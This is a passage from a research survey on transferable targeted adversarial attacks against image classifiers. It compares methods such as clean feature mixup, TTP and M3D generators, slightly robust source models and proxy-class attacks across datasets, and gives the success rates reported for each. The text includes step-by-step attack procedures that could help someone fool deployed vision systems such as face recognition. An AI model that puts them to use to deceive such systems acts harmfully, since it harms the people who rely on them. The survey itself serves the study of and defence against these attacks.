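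*Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) proposes clean feature mixup, which adds interference inside the network instead. It stores the features of unaltered images and randomly mixes them into those of the altered image as the source model processes it. The perturbation has to produce the target's features despite the mixing, which favours perturbations that express the class in several ways. Zeng and colleagues point out that this attack needs other images. It uses the other images in the batch, so the attacker doesn't have to collect pictures of the target class.

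Zeng and colleagues began by mapping the regions a network relies on most to recognise the target class. For a cross-entropy attack computed on VGG-16, the source model's regions covered only 38% of ResNet-50's on average. The perturbation had put features of the target, a marmoset, in places that VGG-16 relies on but ResNet-50 doesn't. Their method divides the image into a grid of 16 blocks. At each step, it picks nine at random, places each on a blank background, and pushes all nine, along with the full image, toward the target class. This raised the coverage to 65%.

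This "everywhere" scheme can be added to other attacks. The table gives targeted success rates (%) without and with it, for random targets and 200 steps. For the first two source models, each figure is an average over Inception-v3, VGG-16, a Swin transformer and either DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50. For VGG-16 as the source, each figure is an average over Inception-v3, the Swin transformer, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50.

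| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From DenseNet-121 | From VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1 / 36.8 | 8.7 / 30.5 | 0.2 / 10.2 |
| Logit | 38.6 / 49.7 | 24.2 / 38.5 | 7.7 / 15.2 |
| Self-universality | 42.2 / 50.7 | 28.8 / 39.8 | 9.6 / 16.0 |
| Clean feature mixup | 60.9 / 69.8 | 51.6 / 61.4 | 17.7 / 26.1 |

Self-universality adds only a few points to the logit attack. Clean feature mixup adds 22 points when the source model is ResNet-50 and 27 when it is DenseNet-121, more than the everywhere scheme adds to any attack in those columns.

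Zeng and colleagues also compared the everywhere scheme with TTP on TTP's ten classes, again using ResNet-50 as the source model. Over the four unseen networks, TTP averaged 59.8% and the logit attack with the everywhere scheme averaged 53.9%. Clean feature mixup with the scheme averaged 75.5% and beat TTP by 14 to 19 points on every network.

Attackers can also exploit the middle layers without class images. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) takes a finished output-layer attack and fine-tunes it in feature space. An earlier attack of this type strengthens middle-layer features associated with the target and weakens those of the original class. The new fine-tuning raised the success rate of a cross-entropy attack from 11.3% to 50.3% when transferring from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, and from 19.0% to 50.7% when transferring from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. The multi-layer Feature Distribution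 Attack, which needed five classifiers trained for the class, reached a similar 50.1% on the second pair. The number of steps and the test images differ, so the similarity is partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that some of the success once credited to class classifiers came simply from working on middle-layer features.

### Slightly robust source models

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon kept the logit attack but changed the source model to ResNet-50s that other researchers had adversarially trained to resist perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length. A length of about 0.1 worked best, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by the full 16 units produces a perturbation about 24 long, so "slightly robust" means resistant to perturbations less than 1/200 as long as the attack's.

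The attack altered 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and used each class as the target once. It ran for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16. In the table, ViT stands for vision transformer, and targeted success rates are in percent.

| ResNet-50 used as the source | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0 | 77.9 | 43.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
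| Robust to length 0.1 | 78.8 | 84.0 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Robust to length 1 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Given only a label, the attack from the slightly robust model reached 78.8% on VGG-16, compared with the 43.5% reported for the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack. The gain over the ordinary source is proportionally largest on ViT and CLIP, which that source barely affects. The robust and ordinary ResNet-50s learned from the same photographs and labels, so the improvement doesn't come from additional information about the target class.

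Springer and colleagues attribute it to shared features. They altered photographs to match another image's features on the source model, then checked whether the features also matched on unseen networks. On VGG-16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with the ordinary source model, 0.53 with the slightly robust one, and 0.33 again with a model robust to perturbations of length 5. They think a little adversarial training steers a network away from fragile features that few other networks use, while a lot of it also removes non-robust features that ordinary networks rely on.

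The ordinary source reached 43.6% on Inception-v3 here but 9.4% in Zhao and colleagues' test, with the same attack and the same two architectures. The two tests used different photographs and targets, and probably different weights. Results can evidently differ more between papers than between attacks.

Zeng and colleagues attacked the same four unseen networks using an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 as source models. The robust one, trained against perturbations of length only 0.01, raised the logit attack's average success rate from 38.6% to 46.0%, although the rate on VGG-16 fell from 61.9% to 55.9%. It raised the average for clean feature mixup with the everywhere scheme only from 69.8% to 71.2%, so a better source model and a better attack apparently correct much the same weakness.

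Awad and colleagues studied robust sources on a larger scale, but only with untargeted attacks. They prepared an ordinary and a robust (adversarially trained) version of each of 36 architectures. For the transfer tests, they used both versions of four small networks as sources and attacked both versions of eight larger, unseen networks. The tests used 2,000 photographs and a budget of 16. Their attack follows gradients averaged over 20 brightness levels of the image. Replacing ordinary sources with robust ones lowered the accuracy of ordinary unseen networks from 32.9% to 26.6%, and that of robust unseen networks from 48.1% to 13.2%.

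The effect on ordinary networks is modest compared with Springer and colleagues' results. This may be partly because Awad and colleagues trained against larger changes, of up to 2 units per pixel value, which can add up to a length of about 3. Springer and colleagues found that transfer to ordinary convolutional networks declines well before that point.

### The families in one benchmark

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran most of these attacks with a perturbation budget of 16, using the same 1,000 photographs and assigned targets as Zhao and colleagues. Per-image attacks used a ResNet-50 as the source and took 300 steps. The averages below cover the seven unseen, undefended networks, four of which are wholly or partly transformers.

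| Attack | Type | Images of the target class | Average targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Transforms the input | No | 77.6 |
| M3D | Generator | No | 61.9 |
| Everywhere | Transforms the input | No | 54.0 |
| Clean feature mixup | Mixes features | No | 47.6 |
| TTP | Generator | Yes | 36.6 |
| Logit | Changes the loss | No | 14.6 |
| Self-universality | Transforms the input | No | 5.4 |

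The four strongest attacks use no images of the target class. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, but on all seven networks it beats Everywhere, which Wang and colleagues call the state of the art among input transformations.

The lower half of the table is less reliable. The logit attack reached the target on only 57.2% of images on its own source model, where most of the others reached nearly 100%. By default, the benchmark adds each new loss to a plain momentum attack, apparently without the random resizing that Zhao and colleagues found essential. Self-universality reached 6.2% on VGG-16 in this benchmark, compared with 63.9% in Zeng and colleagues' tests. TTP may also have had a handicap, because it did no better on ResNet-50 (71.1%) than on VGG-16 (71.8%), which would be odd if its generators had trained on that same ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against comparing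 attacks across families.

### What each attack costs

| Attack | Images of the target class | Training beforehand | Work per altered image | Source models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Distribution Attack, five layers | All those in the ImageNet training set | Five small classifiers per class | 10 steps | 1 |
| TTP | About 1,300 | One generator per class and source, using 50,000 other photographs | One pass | 1 or 4 |
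| M3D | None | One generator per class, plus retraining of the source networks | One pass | 2 of one architecture |
| Logit | None | None | 300 steps | 1 or 4 |
| Logit with everywhere | None | None | 200 steps on 10 images each | 1 |
| Logit from a slightly robust source | None | Adversarial training once for all classes, or a download | 300 steps | 1 |

The logit attack took Zhao and colleagues about three seconds per image. Whether a generator saves time depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter. One training pass of TTP computes gradients for 50,000 photographs and their 50,000 copies, as many as the logit attack needs for about 330 images. Twenty passes would correspond to about 6,700 images. The everywhere scheme needs 2,000 gradients per image, so a generator needs fewer in total after about 1,000 images at most. These figures leave out the computation needed to run the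 generator itself. A generator is therefore the better choice for an attacker who wants models to classify a large stream of photographs as snowmobiles, while a per-image attack is better for one who wants a single image in each of many classes.

This speed comes from using a generator, not from target images, and M3D has it too. Target images gave a lead of 4 to 6 points over the logit attack, with one ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 16, but some of that lead may come from the generator, since the logit attack is a per-image attack. Target images may help more when the source model is poor. TTP reached 45.87% from VGG-19 to ResNet-50, while the best attack in Zeng and colleagues' tests reached 34.7% from VGG-16, though those tests used random targets instead of ten fixed ones. But M3D, using only a label, more than doubled TTP's rate from VGG-19 to ResNet-152.

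None of these studies adds images of the target class to the strongest label-only attack while keeping everything else the same. TTP's matching loss could be added to M3D's training without much difficulty, and the result would show whether the images still help once the attack no longer depends on the quirks of one source model. The evidence so far is that an attacker doesn't need the images if the target is one of the source model's classes. Otherwise, the model has no score for the target class that the attacker can raise, so the attacker needs another source of information about the class.

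## Experiments that vary the data the two models share

Nearly all the attacks described so far transferred between networks trained on ImageNet, and so on the same photographs and labels. Their success could have several causes. Both networks may have learned quirks of particular photographs, such as a watermark that appears on many pictures of one class. Both may have learned distinctions that matter only because of how ImageNet divides up its classes. Or both may have learned what snowmobiles generally look like, which a network could learn from any large set of snowmobile pictures. Any of these would make attacks transfer, so tests within ImageNet can't show which is responsible, however many architectures they cover.

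Researchers can separate them by training the two models on data that overlaps less. This also makes the tests more realistic, since a company may well keep private the photographs it trained its classifier on.

### Similar classes, different photographs

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, which introduced the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack, includes tests of this kind using two small datasets built from ImageNet. The datasets, split A and split B, have 15 broad classes each. Ten of these classes appear in both splits, but each split fills them with different ImageNet classes, so the splits share no photographs. For example, "bird" covers brambling, junco, bulbul, jay and magpie in split A, and house finch, indigo bunting, robin, chickadee and water ouzel in split B.

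The table shows targeted success rates, in percent, for attacks transferred from a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121 trained on split B. The ResNet-50's training data varies by column.

| Attack | Split B | Split A | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, output layer | 21.4 | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| One layer | 60.8 | 45.8 | 21.0 |
| Five layers | 75.4 | 61.9 | 45.5 |
| Five layers plus output term | 78.5 | 63.1 | 36.3 |

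When the two models share no photographs, the strongest attack's success rate falls from 78.5% to 63.1%, about four fifths of its original value. The momentum attack's rate falls to just over half. In the opposite direction, from split B to split A, the strongest attack's rate falls from 77.8% to 56.2% and the momentum attack's from 19.2% to 11.4%. Most of the transfer between these networks evidently doesn't depend on quirks of individual photographs.

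With only 15 classes, the unseen model has few possible wrong labels, so these rates look high compared with those on the full ImageNet. The momentum attack is also a weak baseline, and later label-only attacks might transfer much better across the splits.

The splits still have a lot in common besides the ten classes. The same project collected all the photographs in the same way. Many pictures in both splits probably show a small bird on a branch against a blurred background, so a perturbation could transfer by imitating the branch.

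### When one model's data include the other's

The source model in the last column of the table was trained on all of ImageNet, including every photograph in split B. The five-layer attack still does worse from this model than from the one trained only on split A, which shares no photographs with split B.

The output term, which pushes the source model's final prediction toward the target, also goes from helping to hurting. With five layers, it adds 3.1 points when both models were trained on split B and 1.2 when the source was trained on split A, but subtracts 9.2 when the source was trained on all of ImageNet. The researchers think that in that last case the source's decision boundaries differ too much from the other model's to be useful.

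The bird class suggests how this could happen. A full ImageNet network has no output for "bird", only separate outputs for house finch, robin and other species. Raising the probability of "house finch" means lowering the probabilities of the closest competing classes, which are probably other small birds. The unseen model puts house finches and robins in the same class, so this part of the perturbation doesn't help, and it may remove features that birds share. The small classifiers at the middle layers are probably less affected, because each one separates its class from everything else in ImageNet, and similar birds are only a small part of that.

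The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the source model had learned from only part of the unseen model's data. Against a DenseNet-121 trained on all 1,000 classes, the strongest attack reached a targeted success rate of 12.6% from split A, 12.2% from split B, and 23.9% from a third split with 20 classes. The momentum attack reached 0.9% to 2.7%. A network that only has to tell birds from dogs can ignore the markings that distinguish a robin from a chickadee, so it gives an attacker little information about the finer classes. The error rates were still 59% to 81%, so these attacks often made the unseen model misclassify images without steering it to the target class.

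### No classes in common

An attacker may want to target a class that the source model doesn't have. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, attacked such classes by imitating a similar class that the source model does have, which they call a proxy. They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad classes of five each, then trained the attacker's models on 15 of these and the unseen models on the other 15, so the two sets of models shared no photographs or classes.

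To find a proxy, the attacker builds a class-correspondence matrix. Each entry can be written as

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x \in i} \mathbb{1}[f_b(x) = j]$$

where i is one of the attacker's classes, n_i is the number of photographs of it, j is one of the unseen model's classes and f_b(x) is the label that the unseen model gives to photograph x. The entry is the share of photographs of class i that the unseen model labels j.

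Suppose the target is "snake", and the attacker's classes include lizards but not snakes. The attack then goes as follows.

1. Run ordinary lizard photographs through the unseen model. It has no lizard class, but it has to choose one of its 15 labels, and it often chooses "snake".
2. Do the same for the attacker's other classes and fill in the matrix.
3. Look up "snake" and pick a class with a high entry, in this case lizard.
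4. Train small classifiers that recognise lizards from the features at several layers of the source models.
5. Alter a photograph of something else, such as a monkey, until its features resemble those of a lizard.
6. Send the result to the unseen model. The attack succeeds if the label is "snake".

The first two steps break the strict no-query rule, although the attacker needs only labels and sends no altered images. The matrix looked much the same for a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-169 and a VGG-19, so an attacker wouldn't have to rebuild it for every new architecture. An attacker could also easily guess most of the matches.

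Inkawhich and colleagues computed each perturbation on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together, with a budget of 16 and ten steps, and tested it on six networks. In their first test, the two sides had similar classes, such as house cats on one and big cats on the other. In the second, the attacker's side had all the dogs, and the other side had all the cats and road vehicles. The table gives average rates, in percent, for about half of the pairs they tried.

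| Test | Class imitated | Target class | Momentum, targeted | Feature attack, targeted | Feature attack, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spaniel | Either of two other dog classes | 13.8 | 69.2 | 75.4 |
| 1 | Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| 1 | Lizard | Snake | 12.3 | 56.5 | 69.8 |
| 1 | House cat | Big cat | 11.3 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 | Fish | Crab | 5.8 | 25.0 | 61.3 |
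| 1 | Instrument | Clothing | 8.0 | 8.9 | 42.5 |
| 1 | Boat | Large vehicle | 1.1 | 2.1 | 59.9 |
| 2 | Train | Large vehicle | 8.1 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| 2 | Insect | Spider | 7.0 | 44.4 | 55.7 |
| 2 | Spaniel | House cat | 5.1 | 22.5 | 59.7 |
| 2 | Fruit | Fungus | 2.2 | 5.6 | 51.7 |

When images were altered to imitate a lizard, the unseen networks classified 56.5% of them as snakes, which accounted for about four fifths of the networks' errors. The momentum attack, which also used the lizard as a proxy, reached 12.3%. The success rate also depended on the starting photograph and was 84% for monkeys and 32% for clothing.

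The boat attack failed even though it caused errors on 59.9% of the images. If those errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, 4.3% of the images would have been classified as large vehicles, but only 2.1% were. The researchers had chosen this pair, like all the others, because it had one of the strongest entries in the matrix. They conclude that a strong entry is not enough for the attack to work.

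The matrix is probably misleading here because it measures how a network responds to whole photographs. A network without a boat class may label a boat "large vehicle" because its other classes, such as snakes and sports balls, fit even worse. An altered photograph of a monkey still contains the monkey, so the network won't choose "large vehicle" just because the other classes fit worse.

Instruments and clothing may instead have matched because the unseen model responded to musicians' clothes, which often appear in photographs of guitars and cellos. A perturbation that imitates instruments needn't reproduce those clothes, which would explain why the feature attack does no better here than the momentum attack.

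The feature attack averages 32.5% over all 11 pairs in the first test and 21.1% over the 10 pairs in the second. The momentum attack averages 7.3% in the first and 5.2% in the second. The lower rates in the second test fit the idea that transfer depends on features the two sets of classes share, such as scales or jointed legs.

The proxy is also a useful starting point for an attacker who can query the unseen model with altered images. For lizard and snake, adding 1,000 queries per image raised targeted success from 56% to 86%. An attack that used only queries reached 41%.

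### From objects to places

The source and target models in these tests both still learned from ImageNet photographs. Inkawhich and colleagues ran a harder test by attacking networks trained on Places365, a separate collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene, such as campsite and bedchamber. The source models were three ordinary ImageNet networks. The researchers picked 20 promising pairs of classes, of which they counted eight as common to both datasets and 12 as only related.

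| Pairs | Momentum, average (%) | Feature attack, average (%) | Feature attack, range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight common classes | 3.1 | 43.7 | 20.9 to 80.8 |
| Twelve related classes | 2.3 | 26.4 | 6.6 to 59.5 |

Having a class in both datasets didn't guarantee success. Shoe shops and barns are in both, but the attack succeeded 80.8% of the time on shoe shops, its best result, and only 20.9% of the time on barns. Among the related pairs, imitating a mountain tent produced "campsite" 59.5% of the time, while imitating a geyser produced "hot spring" only 6.6% of the time. A tent is a typical part of a campsite, so it is useful evidence for a network that classifies scenes.

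The division between common and related classes is rough. The researchers counted ImageNet's "beacon" and Places365's "lighthouse" as different classes, although ImageNet's beacons are lighthouses. That pair reached only 12.7%, so moving it to the common classes would bring the two averages closer together.

The attacker also knew more than the phrase "a small amount of queries" implies, because the researchers built the matrix for this test by running all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set through a Places365 model. An attacker could skip this step by guessing the pairs from their names, but might then choose more pairs like geyser and hot spring.

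### Training on paintings or without labels

Attackers can also vary the data by using generators, which they can train on any images. Naseer and colleagues trained some of their TTP generators to alter paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, but still tested them on photographs. Wang and colleagues both trained and tested TTAA and TTP on paintings. The table gives average targeted success rates, in percent, after training on photographs and after training on paintings. The first column of results covers four unseen networks and the other two cover six.

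| Source model | TTP, tested by Naseer and colleagues | TTP, tested by Wang and colleagues | TTAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 37.9 / 36.5 | 36.9 / 36.7 | 76.0 / 42.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.7 / 77.5 | 67.8 / 58.1 | 82.1 / 68.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.4 / 59.6 | 60.4 / 52.7 | 70.7 / 61.5 |

In Naseer and colleagues' tests, training on paintings instead of photographs lowered TTP's scores by about two points at most, and on two pairs of networks the generators trained on paintings did slightly better. TTP evidently doesn't require training photographs like those it will later alter.

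This is much weaker evidence about shared data than the term "cross-domain" implies. Both the source model and the unseen model were still trained on ImageNet, and the target class's pictures, about 1,300 of them, still came from its training set. Only the images to be altered were different, and they contain little or no information about the target class.

TTAA loses more, especially with VGG-19 as the source model, where its average falls by 33 points. Its feature discriminator may be responsible, because when the altered images are paintings, the discriminator can most easily tell them from real photographs of the target class by the paint. The generator would then use part of its budget to make paintings look like photographs, which doesn't make them look more like the target class. That wouldn't explain why the loss is so much smaller with the other two source models.

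It is also not entirely clear what Wang and colleagues changed. They write that the source models in this test were trained on paintings, but their setup lists only the standard versions of VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which normally come with ImageNet weights. If the source models really were trained on paintings, the test would be much stricter than Naseer and colleagues', and the drop would be less surprising.

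Naseer and colleagues also tried a source model trained without labels. They used MoCo, a method that trains a network to match two altered versions of the same photograph. The network has no class scores or class boundaries, but TTP can still use it by comparing features. With this source model, TTP did better on the unseen models than GAP and CDA, the two generators that rely on a labelled source model. The attacker therefore doesn't need the source model's class boundaries. However, someone still had to sort the 1,300 target pictures, which amounts to labelling them, and the standard version of MoCo is trained on the ImageNet photographs.

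### One example image instead of a label

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) argue in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* that TTP, TTAA and similar attacks aren't really cross-domain, because the source model and the target images give the generator information about the target dataset during training. Their own generator, CD-MTA, takes as input the image to alter and a single example image of the target class, but never a class label.

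The generator turns both images into grids of features, merges the example's features into those of the other image position by position, and produces a perturbation from the result. Training minimises

$$L = 10\,\big[1 - \cos\big(f_l(x'), f_l(x_t)\big)\big] + \big[1 - \cos\big(E(x'), E(x_t)\big)\big]$$

where x′ is the altered image and x_t the example. The first term compares their features at a middle layer l of the source model. The second compares them in E, the part of the generator that reads images, so it favours perturbations from which the generator itself could recover the example's features.

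Like the Activation Attack, this method copies one picture and compares features position by position, which Gao and colleagues had criticised. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair here because the generator has access to the example's layout and can place its features accordingly.

The CD-MTA generator was trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested on the other 800. With a ResNet-50 as the source model, CD-MTA averaged 27.9% over eight unseen networks. GAKer, an earlier generator that also takes an example image, averaged 13.8%, and the text-guided CGNC averaged 1.1%. When CGNC and GAKer caused an error, the wrong label was one of the 200 training classes about 30% of the time, compared with about 20% for random noise, so these generators tended to push images toward their training classes. CD-MTA's share was close to that of random noise.

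The source model had trained on all 1,000 classes, including the 800 that were new to the generator, so its features already contained whatever helps to recognise those 800. The tests on other datasets are stricter because neither the generator nor the source model had trained on those classes. The table gives targeted success rates, in percent, from the same ResNet-50. The rates for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three unseen networks, and the others come from one network per dataset.

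| Dataset | Rate if the example had no effect | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft types) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 10.0 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| STL-10 (10 kinds of object) | 10.0 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
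| SVHN (digits in house numbers) | 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 19.3 |

The second column is needed because the rates are averages over all target classes. If a generator made a ten-class network label every image "truck", it would succeed completely on one target and fail on the other nine, averaging 10%. CGNC is close to this rate on most of the datasets, so its apparent lead over CD-MTA on STL-10 is not meaningful. It probably pushes images toward the same few labels whatever the target.

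CD-MTA's results on birds, cars and aircraft are far above that rate. However, ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and several kinds of car, so the source model had features suited to both. Developers also often build such specialised networks by fine-tuning one pretrained on ImageNet. If these networks were built that way, they shared ImageNet data with the source model.

On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the evidence for targeted transfer is weak or absent. SVHN is the most interesting of the small datasets because house numbers have little to do with ImageNet's classes. CD-MTA reached 19.3% on it, nearly twice the rate expected if the example had no effect. But the generator copies features of the example at their original positions. If it draws a faint 7 over a 3, a network that classifies the image as a 7 may only be recognizing the drawn digit.

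The attacker still needs one picture of the target class, and Gonçalves and colleagues took theirs from the datasets' evaluation images. They consider this realistic because an attacker who wants to impersonate someone to a face recognition system presumably has a photograph of that person.

Their tests of different layers agree with the earlier finding about the output term. Moderately deep features, on a 14 by 14 grid, transferred best to new ImageNet classes and to the bird, car and aircraft datasets. Features from the last layers and the final scores did worse on the new ImageNet classes, which the researchers attribute to biases toward particular classes and datasets.

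### Which kinds of sharing matter most

For transfer, having similar classes at a similar level of detail appears to matter more than sharing photographs. The best evidence comes from the five-layer attack without the output term, used against the network trained on split B. It reached 61.9% from the source model that had similar broad classes but none of the same photographs, and 45.5% from the one that had all the same photographs but ImageNet's finer labels.

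That comparison is confounded because the second source model also had to learn hundreds of classes that split B doesn't contain, which alone may have made its features worse for the attack. Training a ResNet-50 on split B's photographs with their original fine labels would settle this, since only the labels would differ.

The disjoint-class tests also clearly show that the choice of proxy class has a large effect. In the first test, the two models never shared any photographs or classes, yet success ranged from 2.1% to 69.2% depending on which class was the proxy for which target. In the earlier tests, removing the shared photographs lowered the strongest attack's success by only 15 to 22 percentage points, though the attacks differed in some details.

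Attacks still transfer better, by those 15 to 22 points, when the two models share training photographs. The gain could come from quirks that both models learned from the same pictures, or from the models having seen the same species, since photographs of house finches teach a model more about house finches than photographs of magpies do. The splits changed the species along with the photographs, so they can't separate these explanations. An experiment that trained two networks on different photographs of the same species could.

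Keeping a classifier's training photographs secret offers limited protection, because an attacker who can guess the classes and collect similar pictures has most of what they need for the attack.

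## Measurements of which features and mistakes models share

A targeted attack can succeed whether the unseen model's features resemble the target class at every layer or shift toward it only in the last layers. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the model's final label, so researchers have taken measurements inside the networks. They have also trained new networks on adversarial images to see what those images contain.

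### Disruption at each layer

The Feature Distribution Attack relies on small classifiers that recognise a class from the features at one layer, and these can also measure what an attack has done. Inkawhich and colleagues trained them at many depths in three ImageNet networks. They defined the disruption at layer l as the change in the estimated probability of the target class y*:

$$\text{disruption}_l = p(y^* \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - p(y^* \mid f_l(x))$$

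If the classifier at some layer gives a dog photograph a 2% probability of "snowmobile" before the attack and 82% after it, the disruption at that layer is 80%. The attack never uses the classifiers in the unseen model, so disruption there measures how much of the change transferred.

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* measured how much attacks built on ResNet-50 disrupted that model and an unseen DenseNet-121. The momentum attack on the output layer disrupted ResNet-50 most in its last layers and caused very little disruption anywhere in DenseNet-121. The Feature Distribution Attack, applied at its best layer, caused high disruption at nearly all depths in both models.

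Attacks on early layers disrupted those layers most and later ones less, yet caused many errors in the unseen model. A small change near the input grows as it passes through the network, but it doesn't keep pointing toward the chosen class.

The multi-layer attack increased disruption in both earlier and later layers. Without the output term, disruption still fell sharply in the last few layers. Adding the term restored disruption there in both networks, which is consistent with the large gains in targeted success that the term produced.

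Disruption in the last layers partly measures the same thing as the success rate, because a network that outputs "snowmobile" must have snowmobile-like features just before its output. The middle layers are more informative. With DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the source, disruption reached about 80% at some layer of an unseen model, but the best attacks from those sources averaged targeted success rates of only 34% and 18%. Many images must therefore have resembled the target partway through the unseen model and still received another label. The later layers may have recovered evidence of the original object. The small classifiers may also have classified features as the target too readily, since they use only which side of a boundary the features fall on.

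With VGG-19 as the source, disruption in the unseen models never exceeded about 40%. Moving VGG-19's features toward a class evidently has much less effect on the features of other networks.

### The best layer to attack

The best layer was about three quarters of the way through each of the three networks, and it was the same whichever unseen model Inkawhich and colleagues attacked. To see what distinguished this layer, they compared the small classifiers' scores with the source model's output. They ran 500 images through each network, converted both sets of scores for ten classes into probabilities, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A low divergence means that the classifiers' probabilities at that layer are already close to those of the network's final output.

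Agreement was low in early layers and high in late ones, and the best layers for attack were just before agreement began to rise sharply. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that a network first builds features suited to the photographs and the task, then processes them in ways specific to its own design. The best layer would be between these two stages, where the features already describe the classes but are not yet specific to one model.

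They also measured how well each layer separates the classes. Starting from an ordinary image, they took tiny attack steps until the small classifier for a class was 99.9% certain. Separability is the average number of steps needed to reach a different class minus the number needed to reach the image's own class. DenseNet-121 generally had the most separable features and VGG-19 by far the least, which matches their ranking as source models. Changing the class on DenseNet-121 therefore takes more steps, but the resulting attack transfers better. The extra steps may make the perturbation include more of what distinguishes the target from other classes.

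These findings fit a shift from task features to model-specific ones, but they don't prove it. Agreement with the final output should rise toward the end of any network, even if every network processed its features the same way. Inkawhich and colleagues compared each layer with its own network's output. Comparing it with another network's features would be a more direct test. The separability ranking is also based on only three networks.

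Later results suggest that the last layers contain plenty of information that other networks share. This counts against a simple version of the idea, in which those layers are mostly model-specific and attacks on them should transfer poorly. Adding the source model's final prediction to the one-layer attack doubled its success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and the logit attack, which uses only a final score, did better still on the same pair. A ten-step cross-entropy attack extracts little of this shared information.

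### Images grown from noise

A perturbed photograph of a dog still contains a dog, so the unseen model's label depends on both the dog and the perturbation. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* avoided this by starting from random noise instead of a photograph and changing it until the source model classified it as a chosen class. Researchers call these images distal adversarial examples. The attacks ran for 200 steps with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and each of the 4,000 images had a random target class.

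Ordinary projected gradient descent on the output layer of ResNet-50 produced images with a targeted success rate of 10.1% on DenseNet-121. An attack on four middle layers and the output reached 65.8%. The target was among DenseNet-121's five most probable classes for 21.0% of the images from the first attack and 85.3% of those from the second. On VGG-16, the success rates were 6.1% for the first attack and 48.1% for the second.

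Even 10.1% is about 100 times the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. A pattern computed from one network's final scores, without a photograph, therefore contains something that a differently designed network associates with the same class. Using the middle layers makes the other network much more likely to assign the pattern to that class.

The gap between the two attacks is weaker evidence about class distributions than it seems, because the label-only attacks that Zhao, Liu and Larson ran on this test did better than the multi-layer one. A good enough attack can find the shared patterns using only the label.

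### Perturbations that outweigh the photograph

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, a different group from the one behind the concept-based attack, measured how much the photograph and the perturbation each contribute to a network's response. They used the whole list of 1,000 class scores, not just the highest one. If L_a is the list for the photograph alone, L_b for the perturbation alone and L_c for their sum, then the correlations

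$$r(L_a, L_c) \quad\text{and}\quad r(L_b, L_c)$$

show which of the two dominates.

They first checked the measure by adding two ordinary photographs together. In one example, the photographs' correlations with the sum were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network labeled the sum "wood rabbit", the label of the photograph with the higher correlation. When they repeated this with 1,000 pairs, the sum received the label of one of its two photographs in 445 cases, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of them.

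The researchers then examined universal perturbations, single patterns that change the labels of most photographs. On VGG-19, a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" dominated the network's response so strongly that the photograph's own correlation fell to nearly zero, even though a person would have seen mainly the photograph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such perturbations are features and that photographs act like noise added to them.

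Perturbations computed for one photograph gave the opposite result. When the network received one alone, its scores looked much like those for random noise. The perturbed photograph still correlated more with the original photograph than with the perturbation, yet the network misclassified it. The perturbation evidently produced features of the target only when combined with that photograph.

The main experiments used one photograph, one target class and one network, although the supplement adds others, and they didn't measure transfer. But the contrast fits two other results. Other networks could often recognise C-GSP's perturbations without a photograph, and Wei and colleagues found that the kind of attack that transfers better also works on more photographs. A perturbation that needs its photograph probably also depends on how one particular network combines the two.

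Zhang and colleagues used the finding to create targeted universal perturbations without the network's original training data. The photographs serve only as background, so almost any will work. This may explain why TTP's performance dropped so little when its generators trained on paintings.

### Useful features that people don't notice

The measurements so far show that networks respond to similar patterns, but not whether those patterns are real evidence of a class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them are. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that for some positive ρ

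$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is robust if this still holds, for some positive γ, after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

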